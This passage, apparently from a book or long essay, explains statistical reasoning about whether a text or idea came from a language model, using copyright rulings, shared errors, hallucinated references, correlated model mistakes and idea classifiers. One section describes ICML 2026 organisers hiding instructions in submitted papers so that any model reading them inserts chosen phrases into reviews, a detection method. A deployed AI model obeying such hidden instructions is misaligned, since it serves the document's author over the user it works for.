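The comparison with the public domain rules out common sources. Two people who photograph Niagara Falls from the same place, in the same weather and at the same time of day and year, can produce identical pictures without copying. "A similarity may be striking without being suspicious," Posner writes. But Preston looked like Squealer and not much like a real pig. It had three toes, whereas real pigs have cloven hooves, and GMA could not name any fictional pig that it resembled. GMA's designer swore that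 she had never looked at Squealer before submitting her drawing. Posner assumed this was true, but the finished toy was much more like Squealer than the drawing was, and GMA offered no evidence of how the drawing had become the toy. The court upheld a preliminary injunction against selling Preston, though Posner warned that the facts might look different after a full trial.

GMA did not contest the injunction on its cow, which was nearly identical to Ty's cow, Daisy. Posner inferred that GMA must have had access to Daisy, and therefore probably to Ty's pig, Squealer, as well. Tushnet (2024), in *Revisiting Ty v. GMA*, has never been convinced that the pigs were substantially similar. A colour picture showed that the cows were much more alike, and she thinks this plausibly influenced the court's reasoning about the pigs. The cow is a good reason to raise the prior probability that GMA copied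 the pig, but it doesn't make the two pigs any more alike, and their similarity still has to be assessed just as carefully.

The Seventh Circuit came closest to Darwin's principle in *Bucklew v. Hawkins* (2003). It allowed an inference of copying without further evidence when two works share "details of such an arbitrary character" that independent duplication is very unlikely.

In the German case *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the question was whether a model's output had come from human writers' work. GEMA, a society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025, the Munich regional court LG München I found in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics.

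OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the models on the lyrics, so access was certain. GEMA's lawyers had used custom chatbots with web search turned off and asked simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" The replies contained altered but clearly recognisable versions of the songs. OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked these replies. To show how a user could do so, it gave the chatbot thirteen riddles whose one-word answers, including the answer to six times six, together spelled out lines from two of the songs. But the riddles determined every word of the output, whereas GEMA's questions supplied little more than a title. The judges also ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex.

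They did not calculate a probability, but a simple example shows why length matters so much. Even if a model without the lyrics had a 50 percent chance of guessing each word from the words before it, its chance of getting a hundred in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Multiplying these probabilities doesn't assume that the words are independent, because each probability already takes the earlier words into account. Few paraphrased arguments contain close to a hundred separate details.

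In GEMA v. Suno, decided in July 2026, the same court (LG München I, 2026) had to decide which features of a song a prompt determines. GEMA's staff and lawyers had given Suno's music generator the original lyrics, title and style of six songs, and it had produced recognisable versions of the music. Suno argued that the lyrics had determined the rhythm and the shape of the melody. The judges replied that lyrics mainly affect where the stresses fall and leave open the pitches, harmony, tempo and most of the rhythm, so a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance track. A matching melody was therefore evidence that the model had memorised the song.

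According to the law firm Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), the Suno ruling was not final in August 2026, and the OpenAI case was still under appeal.

### Choosing features after seeing the match

If a reader searches a column for matches after seeing the chatbot's replies, multiplying the ratios of the matches he finds misleads him even more. The product can be far off even if each ratio is correct.

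Suppose a column has 40 independent features, and each has a 30 percent chance of matching the chatbot's replies if the column came from the model and a 10 percent chance if it did not. Each match then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A column written without the model has a 58 percent chance of at least four matches. If a reader finds exactly four and multiplies only their ratios, ignoring the 36 features that did not match, he gets 81, which raises a 10 percent prior to 90 percent.

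He also has to count the 36 features that do not match, each with a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. Including them reduces the combined ratio from 81 to about 0.01, and the probability of model origin to 0.1 percent. For the combined ratio to pass 171, he would need at least twelve matches out of 40.

Selecting among the model's outputs causes a similar problem. In the Suno case, GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times for the song "Atemlos durch die Nacht", getting two recordings each time. GEMA then submitted the recording it thought showed the infringement most vividly. LG München I answered that repeating an identical prompt does not steer the model, because its probabilities stay the same. That is true, but choosing the best of 352 recordings can still make a coincidental resemblance up to 352 times more likely.

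A long melody can remain distinctive after this correction. If one unrelated recording in a million would resemble the song as closely, the chance of finding one among 352 is only about 1 in 2,800. But the ratio for the four features of the bus column, already inflated at 1,215, could fall to about 3.5.

The remedy is to choose the list of features, the prompt, the number of replies and the comparison set in advance. The comparison set could be every column about free buses that several newspapers published between 2015 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Someone who does not know which column is under suspicion should then score all the columns against the same replies.

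The old columns show both the unaided rates and which features tend to occur together. If columns that mention the cost of waiting usually mention shift workers too, the scores will show it, so nobody has to guess whether the features are independent.

The comparison set should be sampled at random rather than chosen for similarity. The Bee Gees' tape exposed a gap in Parsons's testimony, but the defence had chosen the songs on it and had an incentive to pick similar ones. A random sample of popular songs from the 1970s would have given a fairer estimate of how often two songs share that many notes.

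A list made in advance may miss the oddest detail in the column. The reader can still use a detail he notices later, but he should also look for it in the old columns and account for how many other details he examined first.

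## Shared errors and hallucinations as evidence of copying

A shared mistake can be better evidence of copying than a shared fact. Suppose a columnist and a chatbot both say that Tallinn made public transport free for its residents in 2011, when the correct year is 2013. If both had given the correct year, the match would be almost no evidence of copying, because anyone who looks up the date finds 2013. The match on 2011 is harder to explain without copying because no fact about Tallinn leads people to that year.

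Suppose that 95 percent of unaided writers who date the change give the correct year, 2013, and 0.5 percent give 2011. The chatbot gives 2013 in 60 percent of its replies and 2011 in the other 40 percent. The correct year then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, which is slight evidence against the chatbot as the source. The wrong year has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.005 = 80, which raises the probability that the date came from the chatbot from a prior of 10 percent to 90 percent.

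If the chatbot wrote 2011 in only one of 200 replies, no more often than unaided writers do, the match would not be evidence of copying.

### Manuscripts, exams and maps

Philologists worked out this reasoning for books that scribes copied by hand. Each scribe introduced mistakes, and the next one copied many of them. In the nineteenth century, Karl Lachmann and other editors used shared mistakes to reconstruct the family trees of manuscripts. Two manuscripts with the same mistake probably descend from one that already contained it, whereas two that agree on what the author wrote may have inherited it through separate lines of copying.

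Scribes could also make the same mistake independently. When two nearby lines end with the same word, a scribe who has just copied the first may accidentally look back at the second and leave out everything in between. The layout of the page makes this omission very likely. The classicist Paul Maas therefore accepted a shared error as evidence of kinship only if two scribes were very unlikely to have made it independently.

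Examiners reason in a similar way when they suspect that one student copied from another. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and a student who copies always matches the neighbour:

| Answer the two students share | Share of all students who give it | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 80% | 1.25 |
| A popular wrong answer | 14% | 7 |
| A rare wrong answer | 2% | 50 |

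If the questions are independent, ten shared correct answers give a combined ratio of about 9, so a single shared rare mistake is stronger evidence than all ten together. But the calculation assumes that the two students learned separately. If they had the same teacher, they may have learned the same mistake in class. The match also doesn't show which student copied.

Mapmakers went further and planted mistakes on purpose. In the 1930s Otto Lindberg and Ernest Alpers of the General Drafting Company put an imaginary town called Agloe, a scramble of their initials, at a junction of dirt roads in New York State. When Agloe later appeared on a map by Rand McNally, a rival company, it looked like proof of copying. But someone had seen the name on a General Drafting map and opened an Agloe General Store at the junction, so Rand McNally could reply that the place now existed. The name still came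 from Lindberg and Alpers, but once other people use an invented name, a mapmaker can pick it up without copying the original map, and its unaided rate is no longer near zero.

### Misprinted citations

When scientists copy references from one another's papers, they also copy the misprints. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, used these copied misprints to estimate how many authors consult the papers they cite. Their main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations by late 2002. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but only 45 of the misprints were different, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

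Call the total number of misprinted citations T and the number of distinct misprints D. Then T − D = 151 citations repeat a misprint that somebody else had already made, and their authors presumably copied it. The other 45 authors get the benefit of the doubt. The share of citing authors who consulted the original, R, is

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

This estimate favors authors by assuming that everyone who made a new misprint had the original at hand. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) reaches the same figure without that assumption. If T is the total number of misprints and D the number of distinct ones, each new misprint is copied into (T − D) / D, or about 3.4, later citations on average. Authors who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so correct references should be copied at the same rate. Each reference taken from the original therefore has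 about 3.4 copies, and such references make up 1 / (1 + 3.4), or 23 percent, of the total. Allowing for new misprints in the copies lowers the estimate to 22 percent. Across twelve famous papers, the estimates range from 11 to 58 percent.

The method works only if coincidences are rare, and the first paper overstates how rare they are. It gives the chance of accidentally repeating a misprint in one digit of a four-digit page number as 1 in 10,000. But only 36 numbers differ from the right one in a single digit, nine for each position. The volume, page and year of the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper have nine digits in total, which allows 81 single-digit misprints. If authors made all 81 equally often, it would take about 66 separate slips to produce 45 different misprints, and R would rise to about 34 percent.

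Most of the conclusion still holds. If all 196 misprints were independent and spread evenly over 81 possibilities, each would appear two or three times. One appeared 78 times. Without copying, that could happen only if the slip was extraordinarily easy to make, as it was with the scribe's repeated line ending.

A repeated misprint is good evidence that an author copied the reference, and weaker evidence that the author never read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that nobody can rigorously prove the paper went unread, but they argue that someone who follows a misprinted reference to the original will probably notice the misprint and correct it.

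The misprint also doesn't identify the immediate source. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* discusses a study in which Broadus found that 23 percent of citing papers repeated an error from a renowned book. Broadus assumed that their authors had copied the book, but many may have copied a third publication that contained the same error. The columnist's wrong date for Tallinn could likewise come from a website that took it from a chatbot, or from an older website that was also the chatbot's source.

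### How often a model repeats an invention

A hallucination, meaning a false statement or invented item that a model presents as fact, is most useful for attribution if the model produces it repeatedly. The clearest measurements come from programming, where it is easy to check whether something exists. Programmers download packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, by name from public registries. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist.

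Spracklen and colleagues collected package recommendations from 16 models. According to the summary in *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7 percent of the recommended packages did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names. Spracklen's group also reran a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. About 43 percent of the invented names reappeared in all ten runs, and 39 percent in none.

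A model may give one invention every time someone asks the same question and another only once. A reader can't reliably distinguish the two by asking ten times. If the model produces an item in 1 percent of its replies, ten replies have about a 90 percent chance of all lacking it. Yet even that low rate would give a likelihood ratio of 1,000 if only one unaided writer in 100,000 came up with the same item.

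Repeated hallucinations seem to be getting rarer. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models invent fewer packages, and that the names they invent tend to appear once rather than recur. A reader who suspects that a current model was the source may therefore have to work with errors that are hard to reproduce.

Very small models still invent a great deal. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, and one small model invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it recommended. The average across all eight was 24.7 percent under ordinary conditions. It would have been 32.3 percent if modules that come with the programming language, and so need no registry entry, had been counted as invented. Similarly, when a reader can't find the source of a strange statistic in a column, a chatbot may have made it up, or the reader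 may not have looked in the right place.

### Inventions in scientific papers

Organisers of ICLR, a machine learning conference, list hallucinated references among the usual results of extensive or careless use of language models. Some appear in print. In November 2025, Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows corrections to the scientific record, reported that the publisher Springer Nature had flagged a paper for citing an article attributed to the site's cofounder, who had not written it.

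An invented reference does not prove that a writer copied from a language model, even though it contains many arbitrary details and there is no real article for two people to find separately. Researchers were citing one nonexistent article well before chatbots could have supplied it. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor at Leiden, came across the reference, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in an Elsevier journal's instructions to authors.

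*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) describes how Kroonenberg investigated a cited article that did not exist. Elsevier had made it up to illustrate its reference format, and the journal was imaginary too. *The “phantom reference”* (Retraction Watch, 2017) reports almost 400 citations of the article in the Web of Science, a large index of scholarly papers. Two years later, according to Harzing, there were more than 500.

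In *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) blames the phantom reference on sloppy writing, sloppy quality control and possibly a software bug. She acknowledges in the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that some authors may have forgotten to delete the template's text from their reference lists.

If a 2026 paper and a chatbot both give the invented Van der Geer reference, they almost certainly have a common source, since nobody would independently come up with the same three names, title and page numbers. But that source is Elsevier's template, which could have reached the paper's author and the model's training data by different routes. Before attributing an invented reference to a model, a reader should search for it in texts older than the model.

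The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is harder to trace. It is nonsense, and authors who use it usually mean *scanning* electron microscopy. In February 2025 Retraction Watch reported that a Russian chemist had noticed the phrase in a published paper and flagged it under a pseudonym on the discussion site PubPeer in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found it in several others, most of them with authors in Iran. He suggested that a computer had misread a 1959 article in which "vegetative" and "electron microscopy" appear side by side in adjacent columns, and that a language model had learned the resulting phrase.

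Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested the second part of this idea by giving models snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not, but the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did. The most likely source of the phrase is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training.

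Snoswell and colleagues also found the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. A computer that missed a column break and a translator who missed a dot apparently produced the same nonsense phrase independently.

The strength of a match as evidence therefore depends on the author's language. Suppose that a model writes the phrase in one out of every 100 relevant passages. The likelihood ratio is then 10 for authors translating from Farsi, if one in 1,000 makes the slip unaided, and 10,000 for authors writing in English, if one in a million does. The experiment by Snoswell and colleagues doesn't establish the model's rate, because they measured how models complete sentences from the papers where the error originated, and someone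 drafting a new paper would use a different prompt.

By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers, but several of them may descend from one mistake, so they can't be counted as 22 independent uses of a chatbot or 22 independent errors. Magazinov suspected that a network of fraudsters had plagiarised machine-generated text from one paper to the next. One of the papers, since retracted, matched a 2022 Telegram advertisement, in Farsi, offering authorship.

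The origin of the disease "bixonimania" is certain because its inventor has explained how she made it up. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web reaches language models. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes putting the word into blogs and preprints (papers posted online without peer review). She filled them with jokes. *Bixonimania* (2024), the preprint posted on 6 May, reports on "fifty made-up individuals" and credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation with funding the research.

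Chatbots had mentioned the invented disease even earlier. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* dates replies about it from Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT to April 2024. The preprint of 6 May can't have been their source, so the replies were presumably based on the team's blog posts or its other preprint.

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in November 2024 and reports on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence calls bixonimania an emerging form of the condition and links it to blue light. Chatbots had been describing the disease for seven months by then, so readers could easily conclude that a chatbot had supplied the sentence.

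But the sentence cites the preprint by its web address, and the preprint's abstract contains everything in the sentence: a recently identified condition, a possible link to blue light and a call for research into the mechanism. The published paper is consistent with the dermatologists having found the preprint in an ordinary search and read only the abstract. It is also consistent with a chatbot with web access having given them both the claim and the link.

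The match proves that the idea came from Osmanovic Thunström, since nobody had used the word in this sense before her, but the idea need not have come through a model, because anyone could read the preprint. The journal's editor retracted the study in March 2026 because of three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease. Banchhor and colleagues disagree with the decision. Eleven days after the retraction, the preprint server withdrew the paper by the imaginary Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024).

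### Mistakes that people already make

Many false statements are widely repeated. People who write about buses have long quoted Margaret Thatcher as saying that a man who still travels by bus after the age of 26 can count himself a failure, although nobody has found a record of her saying it. A columnist who uses the quotation could have found it in many older columns, and a language model could have learned it from them too.

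If the chatbot's developer had trained it to be careful with quotations, and it therefore used this one less often than columnists do, the quotation would be evidence against model origin, like the call for the transport minister's resignation. The reader therefore has to check whether an error appears in old columns before concluding that only a model would have made it.

### Mistakes that models share

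An error that people rarely make may still be common to many models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

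Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. An examiner who saw this in two students' papers would suspect copying. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the models.

More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Sharing a developer made little difference. On the first leaderboard, it was associated with only about 2 percentage points more agreement after adjusting for accuracy.

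Suppose that ChatGPT always makes the mistake in the column. If a rival model gets the same question wrong half the time, and 60 percent of its wrong answers match the one in the column, it makes that mistake in 30 percent of its replies. The mistake then favours ChatGPT over the rival by a factor of only 3.3, although it might favour models over unaided writers by a factor of hundreds.

Sometimes every model makes the same error, so the error can't be used to tell them apart. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same wrong answer. A few of those answers may be right, since answer keys sometimes contain mistakes. The models would then have agreed because the answer was correct, and someone who relied on the key would mistake their agreement for a shared error.

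None of these comparisons includes people. Writers of multiple-choice questions try to include wrong answers that will tempt someone who half knows the subject, so unaided people probably also favour some wrong answers. If 60 percent of unaided people who miss a question choose the wrong answer that models choose most often, then giving that answer is little evidence that someone used a model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' answers are after allowing for how often both are right. The allowance is necessary because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of the questions even if they have nothing to do with each other. The measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), takes the agreement beyond chance and divides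 it by the most there could be:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on one question, multiply the probability that the first model gives to each option by the probability that the second model gives to it, and add up the products. The observed agreement is the average over all the questions. The chance agreement is

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1 / (n − 1)

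where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and n is the number of options in each question. The first product is the chance that two unrelated models are both right. The rest is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.

An older measure, error consistency, has the same overall form as CAPA but counts any two wrong answers to the same question as agreement. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each, and each model puts all its probability on one answer per question. Each model is right on 900 questions, with both right on 850 and both wrong on 50. The chance agreement for CAPA is then 0.81 + 0.01 ÷ 3, or about 0.813.

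| Identical answers among the 50 questions both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

CAPA is above zero even in the first row because the models miss the same questions far more often than unrelated models would. Unlike error consistency, CAPA rises as the models give more of the same wrong answers. Goel and colleagues found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

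CAPA could also compare a person's answers with a model's, but a positive score would not show that the person had used the model. The formula assumes that unrelated parties spread their wrong answers evenly over the options, but popular misconceptions make some wrong answers more common than others. It would be better to compare the person's score with the scores of people who had answered without a model. CAPA describes a whole set of answers, so it can't show whether someone copied a particular one.

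### When the mistake is missing

If the columnist gives the right year for Tallinn, that is only weak evidence that she didn't use the chatbot, because she may have checked the date or an editor may have corrected it. Suppose that the chatbot gives the wrong year in 40 percent of its replies, as before, and that writers and editors catch four out of five of these mistakes. The wrong year then survives in 8 percent of the columns that used the chatbot. The right year appears in the other 92 percent, compared with 99.5 percent of columns written without the chatbot, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.92. That lowers a 10 percent probability of model origin to only 9.3 percent.

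Checking also weakens the evidence when the mistake does appear. The likelihood ratio for the wrong year falls from 80 to 16 (0.08 ÷ 0.005), and the probability that a model was the source falls from 90 to 64 percent.

Maas drew a similar distinction for manuscripts. If one manuscript has an error that another lacks, the second may still be a copy of the first, unless the error is one a scribe could not have corrected. A wrong date is among the easiest errors to correct.

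Corrections can continue after publication. The publisher MDPI changed "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy" in one of the affected articles, so the current version no longer shows the error. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that other authors tried to cite bixonimania and that reviewers stopped them. If so, the published record understates how far it spread. But corrections are not guaranteed. In June 2025 Retraction Watch reported on a paper that had been rejected once for AI use and fake references before it appeared elsewhere almost unchanged.

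### Planted markers

The reader has to estimate how often people would make a natural error unaided. If someone plants a marker instead, choosing its detail at random beforehand, they can calculate the chance of a coincidence.

The organisers of ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, did this to find peer reviews written with a language model by reviewers who had agreed not to use one. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the paper for any model reading it to include both phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

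The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14.4 billion possible pairs. A reviewer who works alone might still use some of these phrases. A review that contains six of them contains 15 pairs, so the chance that one is the hidden pair is about 1 in 960 million. This chance is the same whichever six phrases the reviewer uses, because the organisers drew the hidden pair without regard to anyone's habits. The researchers could therefore prove a limit on false accusations without assuming anything about how people write reviews, as they reported to the Peer Review Congress.

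The organisers also had to allow for the number of reviews they searched. The 795 they flagged were about 1 percent of the total, so they searched roughly 80,000. If every review contained six dictionary phrases and no reviewer had used a model, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one would be about 80,000 ÷ 960 million, or 1 in 12,000. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. In the earlier search of 2,000 columns for the parking auction, by contrast, the reader should have expected three or four false matches.

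These figures cover only coincidental matches. A reviewer who found the hidden instruction and complained about it would also have written the phrases, so someone checked every flagged review by hand. A true match shows that the reviewer used a model at some point, but not whether the reviewer's opinion of the paper came from the model. There will be no match if the reviewer rewords the model's text.

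A planted example would survive rewording better than a planted phrase. Suppose a chatbot's operator listed 1,000 equally suitable examples of workers who depend on late buses, and drew one at random for each user who asked about fares. If the columnist was given a piano tuner who works nights at a concert hall, and her column uses that example, the chance that the match is a coincidence is at most 1 in 1,000, even if piano tuners are every columnist's favourite example. The marker would also survive if she told a colleague about the piano tuner and he used the example in his own column.

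## Classifying ideas as human or model after paraphrase

Usually nobody has planted a marker, and the reader has only the column. He could use a classifier, a program trained on many ideas of known origin to predict the origin of new ones. Several research groups have tested whether a classifier can still recognise a model's ideas after the wording has changed.

### Research ideas after repeated paraphrase

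Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, started with 846 computer science papers published between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A language model extracted the research problem from the first two pages of each paper, with instructions to leave out the solution. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then generated solutions, so that each problem had one human idea and one model idea.

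One problem was a shortage of realistic data for teaching programs to write code from a few examples. The human researchers took pieces of code from programming competitions and paired them with inputs and outputs from the competitions' tests. The model proposed gathering C++ projects from sites such as GitHub and having experts and crowdworkers annotate them. The two ideas match if they are described broadly as using real code instead of artificial code. But the extracted problem already included the lack of real-world data and mentioned C++, so it revealed part of the human answer.

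Language models then rewrote both sets of ideas. In stage 1 they reduced each idea to a three-paragraph summary. In the next four stages they paraphrased it repeatedly in one of four styles: an ordinary paraphrase, a brief summary, a detailed technical account or an explanation for non-experts. The researchers trained classifiers on some of the problems and tested them on the rest.

They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged ideas that came from a model) and recall (the share of model ideas that the classifier flags).

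F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that labels 80 of 100 model ideas and 20 of 100 human ideas as model-generated has a precision and recall of 0.8, and so an F1 of 0.8, usually written as 80. Shahriar and colleagues calculate one F1 for model ideas and another for human ideas, then average them. When the two classes are the same size and the classifier is equally good at both, this average equals its accuracy, and guessing scores about 50.

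The best classifier scored 92.3 in stage 1 and 64.9 in stage 5. Across all classifiers and both training methods, the average drop was 25.4 points.

Part of the early success came from vocabulary. A much simpler statistical model scored 77 on the stage 1 summaries, and words such as "adaptive", "hybrid" and "dynamically" were strongly associated with model ideas. Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to classify, but they scored only about 3 percent below the overall average of 64.5. They leave out technical terms and probably some of the technical content, much as people do when they repeat a chatbot's argument in conversation.

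The drop doesn't prove that the ideas themselves had become indistinguishable. Most of the paraphrasing instructions asked for only the main idea, so each round could remove the arbitrary details that are the best evidence of origin. The paraphrasers were also language models, which may have made the human ideas read more like a model's. And since the papers had been public for years, some of the human solutions may have been in the six models' training data. The experiment would count any of these that a model reproduced as model ideas, making the two classes look more alike than they are.

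### What a classifier's verdict is worth

A classifier's verdict is evidence like any other, and its likelihood ratio is

share of model ideas that it flags / share of human ideas that it flags

If the classifier correctly labels about 65 percent of human columns and 65 percent of model columns, it is about 1.9 times as likely to flag a model column as a human one (0.65 ÷ 0.35). A flag then raises a 10 percent probability of model origin to about 17 percent. For example, if 100 of 1,000 columns came from a model, the classifier would flag 65 of them and 315 of the 900 human columns, so only 65 of the 380 flagged columns would be from a model.

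The same calculation for the best score at each stage, assuming equal error rates for both classes, gives:

| Stage | Best F1 | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability of model origin, from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3 | 12 | 57% |
| 2 | 83.4 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 3 | 72.2 | 2.6 | 22% |
| 4 | 67.2 | 2.0 | 19% |
| 5 | 64.9 | 1.8 | 17% |

Even with the stage 1 classifier, the reader's odds would be not much better than 50-50. To be 95 percent confident from the same prior, the reader would need a classifier that is 99.4 percent accurate.

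These probabilities look low beside the F1 scores because the researchers built a sample in which half of the ideas came from models. In such a sample, 65 percent of the flagged ideas are the model's. Among newspaper columns, the share of ideas that come from models may not be half, so readers have to estimate it themselves.

A classifier with low accuracy can also be useful. One that flags 35 percent of model ideas and 5 percent of human ones is right only 65 percent of the time on a balanced sample, but its flags have a likelihood ratio of 7, so a flag raises a 10 percent prior probability that an idea came from a model to 44 percent. Readers therefore need both flag rates as well as the accuracy.

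### Proposals by student teams

People who use models often develop ideas together with them. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) tried to tell whether student teams had worked with an AI system or only with each other. The 35 teams wrote one-page research proposals and revised them a week later, producing 36 proposals from teams with AI and 34 from teams without it.

The researchers trained their classifier on descriptions of research methods that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote for 1,000 published papers. For each paper, it wrote one description based on the paper's own solution and one based on the research question alone. Because GPT-4.1 worded both, the classifier had to rely mainly on content. It correctly classified 65.7 or 67.1 percent of the students' proposals, depending on which version of the text it read. Always answering "with AI" would have been right 51.4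 percent of the time.

An accuracy of 65.7 percent is 46 correct verdicts out of 70. It gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, the same as for the research ideas after five stages. With so few proposals, the true accuracy could easily be between 55 and 77 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 3.3. Even this range is too narrow, because each team contributed two versions of one proposal.

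Teams with and without AI worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between the topics may have made classification easier or harder. The labels also record whether a team used AI, not who had the idea, and a team may have settled on its method before it opened a chatbot.

### Where reviewers' remarks come from

A peer review can contain one remark from the reviewer and another from a model. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) therefore classified individual sentences by who contributed the insight. They collected 12,660 human reviews of 4,057 papers, all from before 2022. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, then reworded human reviews, expanded lists of weaknesses taken from them, or wrote new reviews from the paper alone.

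GPT-4o compared each sentence in the reworded and expanded reviews with the human source and labelled its insight as human, AI or hybrid. The study treats these labels as the truth, although GPT-4o had partly written the sentences it was judging. It labelled 5.5 percent of the sentences in its own reworded reviews as AI insights, even though it had been asked only to reword the human text.

On the original sentences, the researchers' classifier had F1 scores between 92.2 and 93.6, averaged over three classes weighted by size. After GPT-4o removed hedges, first-person phrases and other signs of style, the scores fell to between 70.2 and 79.2. GPT-4o then reduced each sentence to a plain statement, and the scores fell to between 66.3 and 68.5. For example, a recommendation to add ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time, became "Ablation experiments are absent from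 the paper."

These lower scores are probably still too high. GPT-4o stripped the style only from sentences that models had written, not from the original human reviews. In one of the three test sets, a quarter of the sentences were untouched human prose, which the classifier could still recognise by its wording. Labelling every sentence in that set "human" would have been right 56 percent of the time.

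The classifier also relied heavily on neighbouring sentences. When Zou and colleagues replaced the neighbours with sentences of the same origin from an unrelated review, its score on the original wording hardly changed (92.9, compared with 91.7 for the real neighbours). When they used neighbours of a different origin, the score fell to 31.6. If someone used such a tool on one argument in a column, the result would therefore depend largely on the paragraphs around it.

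The study's most useful result for attribution comes from GPT-4o sorting the insights by the information they required, and it doesn't depend on the classifier. A reviewer can make a field-generic remark, such as a request for more experiments, without reading the paper. A paper-explicit remark repeats something the paper states.

| Kind of remark | Human insights | Model insights | Likelihood ratio | Probability of model origin, from a 10% prior |
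|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field-generic | 18.0% | 44.5% | 2.5 | 22% |
| Explicit in the paper | 21.9% | 38.6% | 1.8 | 16% |
| Inferred from the paper | 3.2% | 2.7% | 0.8 | 9% |
| Judgement based on experience | 28.9% | 11.1% | 0.4 | 4% |
| Outside knowledge | 28.0% | 2.7% | 0.1 | 1% |

The type of remark can be good evidence that an idea did not come from a model, but not that it did. Field-generic remarks make up 18 percent of human insights, so their share of model insights could be at most 5.6 times as high, even if models produced nothing else. A remark that draws on outside knowledge lowers the probability of model origin about tenfold.

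People and models are most likely to converge on field-generic and paper-explicit remarks, because anyone with the paper and an ordinary knowledge of the field can make them. These remarks make up 83.1 percent of the models' insights and 39.9 percent of the human ones. If a reviewer and a chatbot both complain about missing experiments, that kind of match is therefore the weakest evidence that the reviewer got the idea from the chatbot. But the table doesn't show how often a reviewer and a model make the same remark, since two field-generic remarks can be about unrelated things, such as the size of the dataset and the clarity of the prose.

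Another of the study's measurements is hard to reconcile with the finding that models make field-generic remarks two and a half times as often as humans. Zou and colleagues moved each remark to an unrelated paper and asked whether it still held. It did for 24.0 percent of the remarks in the models' own reviews and 21.5 percent of those in human reviews, a much smaller gap than that finding would suggest. Either GPT-4o's categories exaggerate the difference or this test fails to detect it.

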